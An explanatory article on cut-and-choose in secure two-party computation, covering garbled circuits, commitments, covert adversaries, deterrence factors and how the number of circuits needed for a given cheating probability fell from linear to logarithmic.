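# Cut-and-choose: how the chance of catching a cheater trades against the cost of checking

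## Garbled circuits, commitments and the deterrence factor

Cut-and-choose is a cryptographic method for checking work that one party must prepare in secret. That party makes several copies of a computation, scrambles each with fresh randomness, and commits to all of them. The other party picks some copies at random and has them opened to check that they are correct. Opening a copy makes it unusable, so the checker runs the computation on the unopened copies. The chance of catching a tampered copy depends on how many copies the parties are willing to process. Designers of cryptographic protocols have studied this trade-off between detection and added work since the 1970s. It also arises when someone wants to check how another party trained or ran an AI model without redoing all the work.

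The usual setting is two-party computation, in which Alice and Bob each hold a private input and want to compute a function of both inputs without either of them learning anything else. For instance, two firms might want to know which of them bid more for a licence without disclosing their bids. A third party they both trusted could compare the bids and announce the winner. In the mid-1980s, Andrew Yao found a protocol that needs no third party. Lindell and Pinkas (2006) published what they believe to be the first explicit proof of its security in *A Proof of Security of Yao's Protocol for Two-Party Computation*.

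Yao's protocol is based on the garbled circuit, which Orlandi and Scholl describe in *Garbled Circuits* (2023) as a tool for evaluating encrypted functions on encrypted inputs while revealing only the output. Alice writes the function as a circuit of logic gates (AND, OR, NOT), encrypts every gate, and sends the encrypted circuit to Bob, who runs it.

### One garbled AND gate

Take a circuit with a single gate. Alice holds a bit a, Bob holds a bit b, and the result is 1 only if both bits are 1. Alice picks two random keys for each of the three wires. A0 and A1 stand for 0 and 1 on her own wire, B0 and B1 do the same on Bob's, and C0 and C1 on the output wire. Because all six are random strings, a person who holds one key for a wire cannot tell which bit it stands for. Alice then encrypts the correct output key under each pair of input keys:

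| a | b | a AND b | Encrypted row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | C0 under A0 and B0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | C0 under A0 and B1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | C0 under A1 and B0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | C1 under A1 and B1 |

She shuffles the four encrypted rows and sends them to Bob, together with the key for her own bit. Bob still needs the key for his. He can't ask for it by name, since that would disclose b, and Alice can't send him both, since he could then try the gate with either value. They use oblivious transfer, a protocol in which a receiver obtains one of two messages and the sender does not learn which. In a simple version, Bob sends Alice two public encryption keys but knows how to decrypt under only one of them. Alice encrypts B0 under one and B1 under the other, and Bob can read only the message he wanted. (A dishonest Bob might arrange to decrypt both, so real protocols add safeguards.)

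Bob now holds one key per input wire, which is enough to decrypt exactly one row. If a = 1 and b = 0, he has A1 and B0. Three rows give him gibberish and the fourth gives him C0. Alice has told him which output key means 0 and which means 1, so he reads off the result, 0, and learns nothing about a. In a bigger circuit, C0 would instead be an input key for the next gate, and Bob would evaluate each gate in turn without learning any intermediate value. The lecture slides *Yao's Protocol* give the total as 4m encryptions and n oblivious transfers for a circuit with m gates and n inputs. A function with a million gates therefore requires four million encryptions, and each additional copy of the circuit requires another four million.

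All of this assumes that Alice garbled the gate they agreed on. Suppose she instead puts C1 in three of the rows and C0 in the remaining one, which makes an OR gate. The four ciphertexts look as random as before, and Bob still decrypts one row and finds a meaningless string. He has some protection with a single gate, because he knows that b = 0 must give the result 0, but almost none in a large circuit. In the bidding example, Alice could garble a circuit that ignores her bid and outputs the last binary digit of Bob's. Bob would get a yes or a no, as he expected, and would pass it on to her. She could not have extracted that digit from the honest circuit by entering a false bid.

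Bob could expose the fraud by asking for all the keys and decrypting every row, but he could then also read Alice's bit by matching the key she sent for her own wire against that wire's two possible keys. Alice could instead attach a zero-knowledge proof, which would convince Bob that the circuit is correct without revealing anything else. Lindell and Pinkas, in *An Efficient Protocol for Secure Two-Party Computation*, judged the general-purpose version of that approach not very practical, and cut-and-choose offered a more efficient alternative.

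### Sealed envelopes

A commitment is the digital counterpart of a sealed envelope. Alice gives Bob a message that he cannot yet read and she can no longer change. *Minimum Disclosure Proofs of Knowledge* (Brassard, Chaum and Crépeau, 1988) sets out the requirements. Alice must be able to open a commitment to only one value, and an unopened commitment must tell Bob nothing about its value, even after he has seen others opened. Committing and opening must also reveal nothing about Alice's other secrets. One common construction uses a hash function, which turns any message into a short fingerprint and makes it infeasible to find two messages with the same fingerprint. Alice appends a long random string to her message and sends Bob the fingerprint of the result. To open the commitment, she reveals the message and the string, and Bob recomputes the fingerprint to check that it matches.

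Alice garbles the bidding circuit ten times, using fresh keys each time. She sends Bob the circuits and ten envelopes, each holding all the keys for one circuit. Bob picks nine circuits at random, and Alice opens their envelopes. He then decrypts every row of every gate and compares the circuits with the one they agreed on. He can't learn her bid from this, because she has not yet sent the keys that encode it. If he finds a fault, he stops and accuses her. Otherwise, she sends the keys for her bid in the tenth circuit, he gets the keys for his own bid by oblivious transfer, and he runs the circuit.

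Alice has to commit to all ten circuits before she knows which one Bob will keep. If she tampers with one, the chance that he opens it is 9 in 10, or 1 − 1/t with t copies.

### Semi-honest, covert and malicious

Whether catching Alice nine times out of ten is good enough depends on what kind of adversary she is. Cryptographers long worked with two kinds. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but studies every message for anything it can learn, and Yao's protocol is secure against such a party without any checking. A malicious party may break the protocol in any way and does not care about getting caught. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) found protection against semi-honest parties too weak for many purposes, and protection against malicious ones excessive and inefficient. They proposed a covert adversary, who is willing to cheat but prefers not to if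 the other side is likely to notice. They had in mind companies, institutions and people in business, politics and diplomacy who could not risk the embarrassment of being caught.

A party cheats if it achieves something in the real protocol that would be impossible if a trusted third party did the computing. Learning the last digit of Bob's bid is therefore cheating, but lying about one's own bid is not, since the trusted third party could not stop that either.

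They then assign the protocol a number, the deterrence factor ε, which is greater than 0 and at most 1. If a strategy would succeed in cheating with probability p, the honest parties must catch the cheater with probability at least ε·p. The factor p is needed because a cheater may behave honestly in most runs. Suppose Alice behaves honestly 99 times in 100 and cheats the other time. Nobody can catch her in more than 1% of runs, so Bob could not meet a flat requirement to catch her half the time. With ε = 1/2 and p = 0.01, he has to catch her in at least 0.5% of runs.

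The guarantee covers every adversary, including one that doesn't mind the risk of being caught, but it does not prevent cheating. If Alice cheats and isn't caught, she may learn Bob's private input or control his result.

Aumann and Lindell give three increasingly strict versions of the definition. The weakest lets a cheater's risk of being caught depend on the honest party's input. Alice could then arrange an oblivious transfer that runs normally if Bob's bit is 0 and exposes her if it is 1, so that she risks being caught only on inputs that make cheating worthwhile. The middle version prevents this by making her decide whether to cheat before she knows anything, but she may still learn Bob's input even when he catches her. Under the strongest version, a caught cheater learns nothing. Aumann and Lindell compare the difference between the last two versions to whether an arrested bank robber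 gets to keep the money. Even at ε = 1, when Alice is certain to be caught if she cheats, the middle version can still leak Bob's input to her, while the strongest amounts to full security.

Two further conditions make the threat of punishment credible. The probability that the protocol leads anyone to accuse an honest party must be negligible, since otherwise a real cheater could blame a glitch. If there are more than two parties, all the honest ones must also name the same culprit.

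If Bob asks for the one envelope that would expose her, Alice can go silent and say that her computer died. Aumann and Lindell's basic definitions allow a protocol to treat a party that stops midway as a cheat, and their main construction relies on this. They argue that an honest party can save its state to disk before every message and resume after a crash, so a crash that destroys the disk at just that moment would look very suspicious. That seems fair for two computers running one short protocol. They concede that the rule may be undesirable, and they describe a variant that never counts an honest halt as cheating but requires a stronger oblivious transfer.

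The undetected-cheating probability, δ, is the chance that a cheat succeeds and nobody notices. In the strongest version, an Alice who has decided to cheat fails with probability ε, the deterrence factor, and otherwise succeeds, so δ = 1 − ε. A deterrence factor of 0.9 leaves her one chance in ten. Some papers write ε for what is here δ, which makes their figures easy to misread. One chance in ten is too high against a malicious party, whom the risk of being caught does not deter. Cryptographers conventionally ask for a δ of 2^-40 or less, about one in 1.1 trillion, a level at which a check is near-sound. They require much lower odds for guessing an encryption key, because an attacker can try billions of keys in private, whereas Alice needs a new run with Bob for each attempt and risks exposure every time. At one attempt per second, she would wait about 35,000 years on average for a success.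 Garbled-circuit protocols that reach this level keep several copies closed and run them all.

### From signatures to electronic cash

The name comes from the way two children share a cake, where one cuts and the other chooses. Brassard and colleagues give this explanation and trace the earliest use they know of in cryptography to Michael Rabin in 1977. Rabin's paper, *Digitalized signatures* (1978), came out of a 1977 workshop at Georgia Tech, so writers differ on which year they give.

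In the scheme that Menezes, van Oorschot and Vanstone describe in *Handbook of Applied Cryptography*, a signer holds 2n secret keys and signs a message by encrypting its fingerprint under each key. The verifier picks n of the keys at random, the signer reveals them, and the verifier checks the n matching entries. If the signer later disowns the signature, a judge obtains all 2n keys and upholds the signature if more than n entries are correct. A signer who plans to disown it must therefore make exactly n entries correct and hope that the verifier picks the keys for those entries. The chance of this is one in the number of ways to choose n keys from 2n. With 44 keys, it is below 2^-40.

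The Encyclopedia of Cryptography and Security's *Cut-and-choose protocol* (2005) also credits this paper but describes it differently, as checking that an integer is the product of two primes of a certain form. The Handbook's account is probably the right one. Leslie Lamport, who improved on the 1978 scheme in *Constructing Digital Signatures from a One Way Function*, recalls that his algorithm, which needed no products of primes, followed fairly easily from Rabin's. Such products are central to a later signature scheme that Rabin presented as new in *Digitalized Signatures and Public-Key Functions as Intractable as Factorization* (1979), but that scheme doesn't use cut-and-choose. The papers' similar titles may have caused the mix-up.

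Chaum, Fiat and Naor (1990), who also credit Rabin, applied the method to digital money in *Untraceable Electronic Cash*. Alice wants a coin that her bank cannot trace, and the bank wants to be able to identify her if she spends it twice. She prepares k components, each hiding her account number in two halves, and sends them to the bank in disguised form. The bank has her reveal k/2 of them, chosen at random, checks that they contain her account number, and signs the other k/2 together as one coin without seeing inside them. When she pays, the shop has her reveal one half of the number, chosen at random, from each component. One payment reveals nothing about the number, but two payments at different shops will almost certainly expose both halves in some component and so identify her. The bank misses a single faulty component half the time, but this does Alice little good, because any sound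 component can still identify her. To be safe she would have to corrupt a large share of the components, and her chance of passing the bank's check would then shrink exponentially as k grows.

Brassard and colleagues get the same exponential gain by repetition. In their protocol, a prover shows that she knows a solution to a logical puzzle without revealing it. In each round she commits to a freshly scrambled version, and the verifier asks her to show either that she scrambled it honestly or that the solution fits. A prover with no solution can prepare for only one of those requests, so the verifier catches her at least half the time, and she survives k rounds with probability at most 2^-k. She must pass every round to cheat successfully, whereas Alice, with her ten garbled circuits, needs only one bad copy to go unchecked, because Bob will run his input through the single circuit he did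 not open.

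## Opening all copies but one: where 1 − 1/t comes from

*Fairplay*, the first complete software system for two-party computation, used the same check that Bob makes on Alice's ten circuits. Malkhi, Nisan and colleagues (2004) reported that with t circuits a cheat succeeds with probability 1/t, and that the extra work grows in proportion to t. They thought this might be enough where a party caught cheating would lose its reputation. Their system compared two 32-bit numbers in 1.25 seconds over a fast network and in about four seconds over a slow one.

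The figure of 1/t was wrong for Fairplay, because Alice could cheat without altering a circuit. Bob received the keys for his input by oblivious transfer after she had opened the other circuits. Mohassel and Franklin, in *Efficiency Tradeoffs for Malicious Two-Party Computation*, noticed that she could swap the two keys in a transfer, so that he got the key for 0 when he asked for the key for 1. Suppose he bids 9, which is 1001 in binary. If she swaps the keys for the first digit, the circuit reads his bid as 0001, which is 1, and he loses to a bid of 2. All the circuits are correct, and so is the transfer, since a sender may offer any two messages in either order. In Mohassel and Franklin's repair, Alice commits in advance to each of Bob's keys together with the bit it stands for. Bob then receives the opening of the commitment along with the key, and her chance of cheating successfully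 falls back to 1/t.

Aumann and Lindell deal with swapped keys by putting the transfers first, and they prove what deterrence factor the whole protocol achieves.

### The protocol step by step

Aumann and Lindell write ℓ for the number of copies, here t. Apart from one change to Bob's input, which comes up below, their protocol runs as follows:

1. Alice chooses the keys for Bob's input wires in all t circuits. For each bit of his input, the two of them run one oblivious transfer, in which she offers two bundles. One holds the t keys that stand for 0 on that wire, one key per circuit, and the other holds the t keys that stand for 1. Bob receives the bundle for his bit.
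2. Alice garbles the agreed circuit t times, using those keys for Bob's wires and fresh keys for all the others, and sends him the results.
3. She also sends commitments to both keys for every wire of her own input, in every circuit. She shuffles each pair, so that opening one commitment later will not show which bit it stands for.
4. Bob picks a random number γ between 1 and t and sends it to her.
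5. For every circuit except number γ, Alice reveals both keys for each input wire and the bits they stand for, and opens the commitments.
6. Bob checks that the revealed keys decrypt each opened circuit to the one they agreed on, that the commitments contain the keys she revealed for her own wires, and that the keys he received in step 1 match the ones she revealed for his. If a check fails, or if no answer arrives, he declares that Alice has cheated.
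7. Alice opens the commitments to the keys for her own bits in circuit γ. Bob runs that circuit and reads off the result.

If Alice swaps a pair of keys in step 1, Bob will find the mismatch in step 6 unless she swapped keys only in the circuit he keeps. Each transfer delivers keys for all t circuits at once, so extra copies make the bundles longer but do not add transfers.

If a message in step 7 is faulty or missing, Bob stops but doesn't accuse Alice of cheating, since no two-party protocol can prevent a party from walking out. Only Bob learns the result. If Alice needs one too, the parties can enlarge the circuit to also output her result, encrypted under a random string that she supplies, with a tag that works as a checksum. Bob sends her the encrypted result and the tag. He can't read her result, and the chance that she accepts an altered version is 2^-n, where n is the length of the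 strings.

### Deriving the deterrence factor

As with the ten circuits, a single bad circuit goes unnoticed only if Bob keeps it, which happens with probability 1/t because he is equally likely to keep each one. If Alice tampers with two or more, he opens at least one bad circuit whatever γ is. She therefore does best by tampering with only one, and Bob catches her with probability 1 − 1/t.

Bob can't improve on this by choosing γ differently. The probabilities with which he keeps each circuit add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/t or more. If Alice knew these probabilities, she would tamper with the circuit he was most likely to keep. As long as he runs only one copy, 1 − 1/t is the best chance of catching her that t copies can guarantee.

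To prove security under their strongest definition, Aumann and Lindell compare the protocol with an ideal world in which Alice can ask a trusted third party to let her cheat. With probability ε, the trusted party exposes her and gives her nothing. Otherwise it gives her Bob's input and lets her choose his result. Aumann and Lindell use a simulator, an algorithm that plays Bob's part without knowing his input, to show that tampering in the real protocol gets her no more than this.

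The simulator runs Alice up to step 4, sends γ = 1 and records her answer. It then rewinds her to the same point, which is possible because she is a program whose earlier state it can restore, and sends γ = 2, and so on up to t. Each circuit should be open in all but one of her answers, so the simulator can tell which circuits are bad. If circuit j is bad, it asks the trusted party to let it cheat. If the trusted party exposes Alice, the simulator sends her some γ other than j, and Bob accuses her. If she gets away with it, the simulator now has Bob's input and can finish the run as he would. In that case it sets γ = j with probability (1/t)/(1 − ε), and otherwise picks one of the other numbers. Overall, γ = j comes up with probability

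(1 − ε) × (1/t)/(1 − ε) = 1/t,

which is what Alice would see in a real run. The recipe makes sense only if (1/t)/(1 − ε) is at most 1, so ε cannot exceed 1 − 1/t here either.

The proof for a cheating Bob also depends on doing the transfers first. The simulator plays Alice without knowing her input, so it can't give Bob a genuine circuit with the keys for that input. Instead, it reads Bob's input from the transfers, gets the result from the trusted party, and includes one fake circuit that always outputs that result. It has to guess which circuit Bob will keep and rewinds him whenever it guesses wrong, so it needs about t attempts on average. If the circuits were sent first, the simulator would have to build the fake one before it knew the result.

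### Why silence counts as cheating

Alice can refuse to open a circuit that would expose her, so in step 6 Bob treats her silence as cheating. If he treated it as a lost connection, she could start again with new circuits, and her cheating would succeed after t runs on average. Bob would never have grounds to accuse her, so the deterrence factor would be 0.

In the variant that avoids penalizing an honest Alice whose computer crashes, Bob keeps γ secret. Alice prepares t packages. Package i contains the openings of every circuit except circuit i, together with the keys for her own input in circuit i. Bob obtains package γ through a 1-out-of-t oblivious transfer, which gives him only that package and doesn't reveal his choice to Alice. If circuit j is bad, every package except package j contains the evidence. A cheating Alice can quit before the transfer, having learned nothing, or complete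 it and be caught with probability 1 − 1/t, so Bob doesn't have to treat a crash as a sign of cheating.

For this, Aumann and Lindell need oblivious transfers that are secure against malicious parties throughout the protocol. Alice can encrypt the packages and send them ahead, so that only short decryption keys have to pass through the transfer. But written out in full, the packages together contain t(t − 1) openings, so this part of the traffic grows with the square of t. With ten copies there are 90 openings, each a list of keys that is usually much shorter than a circuit.

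### A circuit with two sets of keys

Bob would miss both remaining attacks if he only looked inside the circuits. In theory at least, Alice could build a garbled circuit that decrypts to the agreed function under one set of keys for her input wires and to a different function under another set. She would build all t circuits this way, reveal the first set of keys for the circuits Bob opens, and use the second set in the one he keeps. Every opened copy would pass, so she would succeed every time, no matter how many copies there were. Lindell and Pinkas had already warned about such circuits, and Aumann and Lindell believe that many other implementations of Yao's protocol with cut-and-choose may have this problem.

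The commitments in step 3 prevent it. Alice has to choose two keys per wire when she sends the circuits, and in step 7 she can only use keys she has committed to. If she commits to bad keys for some circuit, Bob will find them if he opens it, so she again has to hope that he keeps that one. The trick carries the same risk on Bob's own wires, because he received his keys before the circuits arrived.

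### A key that fails for only one value of a bit

The second attack uses the transfers. For the first bit of Bob's bid, Alice offers the correct keys for 1 and random strings in place of the keys for 0. If his bit is 1, he never sees the bad strings and the protocol runs normally. If it is 0, his keys do not match the ones she reveals in step 5, and he catches her. She learns the bit either way. Lindell and Pinkas point out that Bob cannot even complain if he wants to keep his bit private. They found this weakness in a stronger protocol by Mohassel and Franklin, who had found the flaw in Fairplay. Only the weakest of Aumann and Lindell's three definitions allows this attack.

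The repair, which Lindell and Pinkas had also used, splits each of Bob's bits into m shares. He flips a coin for each of the first m − 1 shares and sets the last one so that the number of 1s is odd if his bit is 1 and even if it is 0. The parties add gates to the circuit to recombine the shares, so the result stays the same, and they run one transfer per share. With m = 3, a 1 becomes 001, 010, 100 or 111, and a 0 becomes 000, 011, 101 or 110, each with probability 1/4.

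Any two of those three shares are independent coin flips, whatever the bit is. If Alice spoils the 0 key for one share, Bob runs into it half the time. If she does so for two shares, he runs into at least one spoiled key with probability 3/4. Neither figure depends on his bit, so she learns nothing from his complaint. To learn anything, she has to spoil the 0 key for all three. If his bit is 0, at least one share is 0, so he always runs into a spoiled key. If his bit is 1, he avoids them only when the shares are 111, so he runs into one with probability 3/4. If she spoils a key for each of m shares, he runs into at least one with probability at least 1 − 2^(−m+1), since he avoids them all only if m − 1 independent coin flips all land on unspoiled keys.

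She does best to spoil keys in just one circuit j, because a bad key that Bob holds in two circuits will always show up in an opened one. For Bob to catch her, his shares must lead him to a spoiled key and he must open circuit j. He chooses the shares and γ independently, so the two probabilities multiply:

ε = (1 − 1/t)(1 − 2^(−m+1)).

If she tampers with a circuit instead, he catches her with probability at least 1 − 1/t, which is higher. The product is the lower of the two figures and is therefore the one that the protocol can guarantee. (Readers of the journal version should watch for two apparent misprints, 1/ℓ for 1 − 1/ℓ in the overview and 2^(m+1) for 2^(−m+1) in the proof.)

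### Choosing the number of copies and shares

Aumann and Lindell give three worked settings. The last column applies them to a Bob whose bid is 32 bits long.

| Circuits (t) | Shares per bit (m) | Deterrence factor (ε) | Opened and used | Transfers for a 32-bit bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2/3 × 3/4 = 0.5 | 2 and 1 | 96 |
| 10 | 10 | 9/10 × 511/512 ≈ 0.898 | 9 and 1 | 320 |
| 25 | 5 | 24/25 × 15/16 = 0.9 | 24 and 1 | 160 |

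Two circuits would also give a deterrence factor of almost 1/2, but only with enough shares to make the second bracket practically 1. Aumann and Lindell consider setting m equal to the security parameter, which is roughly the length of a key. At 128 bits, the 32-bit bid would need 4,096 transfers. Adding a third circuit reduces this to 96.

By the same formula, 11 circuits with eight shares also come close to 0.9, at 0.902, and need 256 transfers. Using 25 circuits with five shares instead saves 96 transfers but requires 14 more circuits. Which setting is better depends on the function. When Malkhi and colleagues timed their system on a fast network in 2004, oblivious transfers took 91% of the running time for comparing two 32-bit numbers, which needs a circuit of 254 gates. They took 54% for a database search with 1,229 gates and only six input bits on the evaluator's side. With a million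 gates and 32 input bits, using fewer circuits would probably be better.

A deterrence factor of 90% is still a standard example. Liu, Lai and colleagues use it in later work on protocols that let the honest party prove to outsiders that the other party cheated.

### The same check inside the oblivious transfer

The formula assumes that the transfers themselves have a deterrence factor of at least ε. In a transfer, Bob is the one who could gain by cheating, because he could obtain both keys for a wire. Aumann and Lindell build their transfers from homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone multiply an encrypted number by a known one without decrypting it. Bob sends Alice an encrypted 1 in the position of the message he wants and an encrypted 0 in the other position. Alice multiplies each of her two messages by the encrypted number in its position and sends back the products. Bob can decrypt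 both, but he gets only the message he wanted, because the other product is 0.

A dishonest Bob would encrypt a 1 in both positions. To catch this, Alice has him prepare k pairs, each supposed to contain a 0 and a 1 in random order. She picks one pair at random to leave unopened, and he opens the rest. He then tells her which way round to read the unopened pair. His choice enters only at that point, so the opened pairs reveal nothing about it. If he has prepared one pair dishonestly, she catches him with probability 1 − 1/k. She checks his encryption keys the same way, by having him generate k pairs and reveal how he made all but one. Here too, a refusal to open has to count as cheating.

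Each transfer takes 2k encryptions, so a deterrence factor of 0.9, with k = 10, takes five times as many encryptions as one of 1/2, with k = 2. Bob can use the same encryption keys for every transfer in a run, and Alice can use one random choice to check them all. If the parties instead use an oblivious transfer that is secure against malicious parties, Aumann and Lindell's protocol gives full protection against a malicious Bob, but Alice can still tamper with a circuit and hope that he keeps it.

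### What a smaller δ costs

The shares add little to that chance. Each additional share halves the gap between the second bracket and 1, and with 20 shares the gap is below two in a million. Nearly all of what remains comes from the circuits, where δ = 1/t, or

t = 1/δ.

Halving the undetected-cheating probability takes twice as many copies. For a function with a million gates, and four encryptions per gate, Alice's work grows like this:

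| Undetected-cheating probability (δ) | Copies (t) | Encryptions to garble them |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 8 million |
| 1/10 | 10 | 40 million |
| 1/100 | 100 | 400 million |
| 1/1,000 | 1,000 | 4 billion |
| 2^-20 | about 1 million | about 4 trillion |
| 2^-40 | about 1.1 trillion | about 4.4 × 10^18 |

At a billion encryptions a second, the last row would take her about 139 years, and Bob would have to check all but one of the circuits. The first few copies raise the deterrence factor the most. Going from t copies to t + 1 raises it by 1/(t(t + 1)), so the third copy adds almost 17 percentage points, the eleventh adds less than one, and the hundred-and-first adds about a hundredth of a point.

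This trade-off is much worse than the one in encryption, where adding one bit to a key doubles the work of an attacker who tries every key but adds almost none for honest users. With a single used copy, Bob can double the average number of attempts Alice needs to cheat successfully only by doubling the work in every honest run.

The method cannot make δ negligible in the cryptographers' sense. A probability is negligible if, for every polynomial p, it drops below 1/p(n) once the security parameter n is large enough. With δ = 1/t, the number of copies would have to grow faster than every polynomial in n, and parties limited to a polynomial amount of work could not write down that many. Aumann and Lindell make the same point about the k pairs in their oblivious transfer. Protocols in which Bob runs several of the unopened circuits instead of one do not need 1/δ copies. *SoK* (2025), a survey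 of secure computation, reports that they need about ρ circuits for a δ of 2^-ρ, or 40 circuits for 2^-40.

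## Using several copies: how the cost of near-certainty fell from linear to logarithmic

When Bob runs a single circuit, Alice needs to get only one bad circuit past his check. If he instead leaves several circuits unopened, runs them all and takes the majority result, one bad circuit can't change the outcome. Alice has to get enough bad circuits past the check to make up a majority of those he runs, and her chance of doing so shrinks exponentially as the number of circuits grows.

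Suppose she sends ten circuits, of which Bob opens five and runs five. To cheat, she needs a majority of the five he runs, at least three, to be bad. If she makes exactly three bad circuits, she succeeds only if all five circuits he opens are among the seven good ones. There are 252 ways to choose five circuits from ten and 21 ways to choose five from seven, so she succeeds with probability 21/252, or 1/12. A fourth bad circuit would lower this to 1/42, so she has the best chance with exactly three.

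With ten circuits, voting hardly helps, since even without it Bob could limit the cheater's chance of success to 1/10 by opening nine and running one. With 30 circuits, voting lowers her chance from 1/30 to about 1/910, and with 50, from 1/50 to about 1/68,000.

Lindell and Pinkas, in *Secure Two-Party Computation via Cut-and-Choose Oblivious Transfer*, give the general rule for opening half of s circuits:

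δ = 2^(−0.311s).

Each additional circuit cuts Alice's chance of success by about a fifth, and 128 circuits reduce it to about 2^-40. For a function with a million gates, she has to compute 512 million encryptions, compared with 4.4 × 10^18 if Bob opened all circuits but one. For an earlier protocol of the same kind, Lindell and Pinkas could prove only δ = 2^(−s/17), which requires 680 circuits to reach 2^-40.

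The best share of circuits to open is about 60%, rather than half, according to shelat and Shen's *Two-output Secure Computation With Malicious Adversaries*. If Bob opens more circuits, he is more likely to find each bad one, but fewer are left to vote, so Alice needs fewer bad ones. Opening 60% gives δ = 2^(−0.32s), so 125 circuits are enough for 2^-40. Compared with opening half, Bob and Alice send three fewer circuits but do about 2% more encryption in total, because checking a circuit takes more work than running it.

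### One input for all the circuits

Once Bob runs several circuits, Alice could enter a different bid in each. For some functions, this would tell her more about his input than any single bid could. Lindell and Pinkas's earlier protocol prevented this with commitments whose number grew with the square of the number of circuits. With 160 circuits and a 128-bit input, Alice had to send 3,276,800 commitments. In the newer protocol, she derives the keys for her input wires from a short list of secret numbers. This gives the keys an algebraic pattern that lets her prove, bit by bit, that she entered the same input in every circuit, without revealing it.

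Lindell and Pinkas also merge the check with the oblivious transfer. In their cut-and-choose oblivious transfer, Bob decides in advance which circuits he will open. He receives both keys for each of his input wires in those circuits, but only the keys that match his input in the others. Alice doesn't learn his selection from the transfer. Because Bob checks the opened circuits with the keys he received, Alice can't offer him one set of keys in the transfer and reveal another set later, so he no longer has to split his input bits into shares.

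### Why Bob must not react when the results disagree

If the circuits give different results, Bob knows that Alice has cheated, but stopping would give her a way to learn his input. Lindell (2015), in *Fast Cut-and-Choose-Based Protocols for Malicious and Covert Adversaries*, illustrates the problem with a single bad circuit. It computes the agreed function if the first bit of Bob's input is 1, and outputs random garbage if that bit is 0. Bob opens half the circuits, so he leaves this one unopened half the time. He would then stop only if the bit is 0, so Alice learns the bit by seeing whether he stops. In the bidding example, she learns whether his bid is in the upper half of the range.

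Accusing Alice would reveal the bit, just as quitting silently would, so Bob has to output the majority result and behave as if nothing had happened. Lindell calls this absurd, because Bob knows that Alice is cheating and can do nothing about it.

Relying on a majority is also wasteful. If at least one of the circuits Bob runs is good, any wrong result will conflict with that circuit's result. Bob needs the majority only to tell which result is right, and if he knew Alice's input, he could find out by computing the function himself.

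### A second computation that gives up the cheater's input

Lindell's protocol, which he first presented in 2013, gives Bob her input in exactly this case:

1. Alice garbles s circuits. For each output wire, she uses the same two keys in every circuit.
2. For each circuit, Bob tosses a coin to decide whether to open it or run it. He tosses again if he would end up opening all of them. He then gets the matching keys for his input wires by cut-and-choose oblivious transfer.
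3. Alice sends him the circuits, along with a fingerprint of each output key. With the fingerprints, he can tell whether an output key stands for 0 or 1, but he can't work out the other key for that wire. Only now does he tell her which circuits he wants to open, and he proves that he did not obtain both sets of keys for the rest.
4. Alice sends the keys for her own input in the circuits he will run, and he runs them. If two circuits disagree about an output bit, he ends up with both keys for that output wire.
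5. The two of them run a second, much smaller computation. Alice enters her input again. Bob enters the two conflicting keys if he has them, and random strings if he doesn't. If he enters a genuine pair, he receives Alice's input. Otherwise he receives nothing. Alice doesn't find out which of these happened.
6. Alice opens the circuits that Bob chose in step 2, and he checks them. If he finds a bad one, he stops.
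7. Alice proves that she used the same input in all the circuits of both computations. Bob outputs the result from step 4 if there was no conflict. If there was one, he uses her input to compute the function himself.

The circuits must stay unopened until step 6 because opening one reveals both keys for every output wire. A dishonest Bob who saw them earlier could use them in step 5 to obtain Alice's input. An honest Alice is otherwise safe, because correct circuits that all receive the same inputs never give Bob both keys for a wire. The proof in step 7 protects Bob. Without it, Alice could enter one bid in the main computation and a different one in the second. If the result then fitted only the second bid, she would know that Bob had found a conflict.

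### Deriving δ = 2^(−s)

By the end of step 3, each circuit is either good or bad, and Alice can no longer change it. If Bob opens a bad circuit, he stops. If he runs at least one good circuit, he gets the correct result, either because no other result conflicts with it or because a conflict gives him Alice's input. He ignores any circuit that produces no valid output keys. So Alice can succeed only if he opens every good circuit and runs every bad one.

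Bob's coins have to fall in exactly that pattern. Each coin does so with probability 1/2, independently of the others, so

δ = 2^(−s).

With three circuits, for example, there are eight patterns, and only one of them lets Alice cheat. Strictly speaking, δ is 1/(2^s − 1), because Bob never opens all the circuits, but the difference is tiny unless s is very small. Forty circuits reduce δ to about 2^-40.

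The coin tosses also keep Alice from knowing how many circuits Bob will open. If he always opened exactly half, she would know how many bad ones to make, and her chance of choosing the right ones would be one in the number of ways to pick half of s circuits. With eight circuits, that chance is 1/70, compared with 1/256 for coin tosses. To bring her chance down to 2^-40, Bob would need 44 circuits if he always opened half, compared with 40 if he tossed coins.

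No other way of choosing gives Alice a lower chance of cheating successfully with the same number of circuits. Bob has at most 2^s − 1 selections that leave him a circuit to run, so one of them must have probability at least 1/(2^s − 1). Alice can guess that selection and spoil exactly the circuits Bob would then run. In *Amortizing Garbled Circuits*, Huang, Katz and colleagues describe the complexity of the 2013 protocols as optimal for cut-and-choose in a single run.

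The number of circuits is now log2(1/δ) instead of 1/δ. The table gives the number needed under each method. Its third column uses the formula 2^(−0.32s), which overstates the exact number by a few circuits.

| Undetected-cheating probability (δ) | Bob runs one circuit | Bob takes the majority, opening 60% | One good circuit among those run is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 100 | 21 | 7 |
| 1/1,000 | 1,000 | 32 | 10 |
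| 2^-20 | about 1 million | 63 | 20 |
| 2^-40 | about 1.1 trillion | 125 | 40 |

To halve Alice's chance of success, Bob now needs one more circuit instead of twice as many. In the example with a million gates, that adds four million encryptions to Alice's work, whether δ falls from 1/100 to 1/200 or from 2^-39 to 2^-40.

### Keeping the second computation small

Bob also has to be sure that the second computation is done honestly. Lindell protects it with the older majority method, which takes about three times as many circuits as the main computation, or roughly 120 for an error probability of 2^-40. This is practical only because these circuits are very small.

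A straightforward circuit would compare Bob's two strings with the key pair for every output wire. For a function with 128 output bits, this would take more than 20,000 gates, not counting XOR gates, which add almost no work with modern garbling. Lindell shrinks the circuit by having Alice choose the output keys so that the two keys for any wire differ by the same secret string. If Bob has both keys for any one wire, he can compute this string. He then enters it bit by bit through oblivious transfers, and each correct bit gives him one piece of a master key. He needs every piece to unlock Alice's input, so a single wrong bit prevents him from learning it. Forty bits of the string are enough to limit his chance of guessing correctly to 2^-40.

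What remains is one AND gate for each bit of Alice's input, however large the main function is. Lindell's protocol therefore garbles fewer gates than majority voting whenever

s|C| + 3sℓ < 3s|C|, which means |C| > 3ℓ/2,

where |C| is the number of gates in the main circuit and ℓ is the length of Alice's input in bits. For a 128-bit input, the break-even point is 192 gates. For a 32-bit bid, it is 48.

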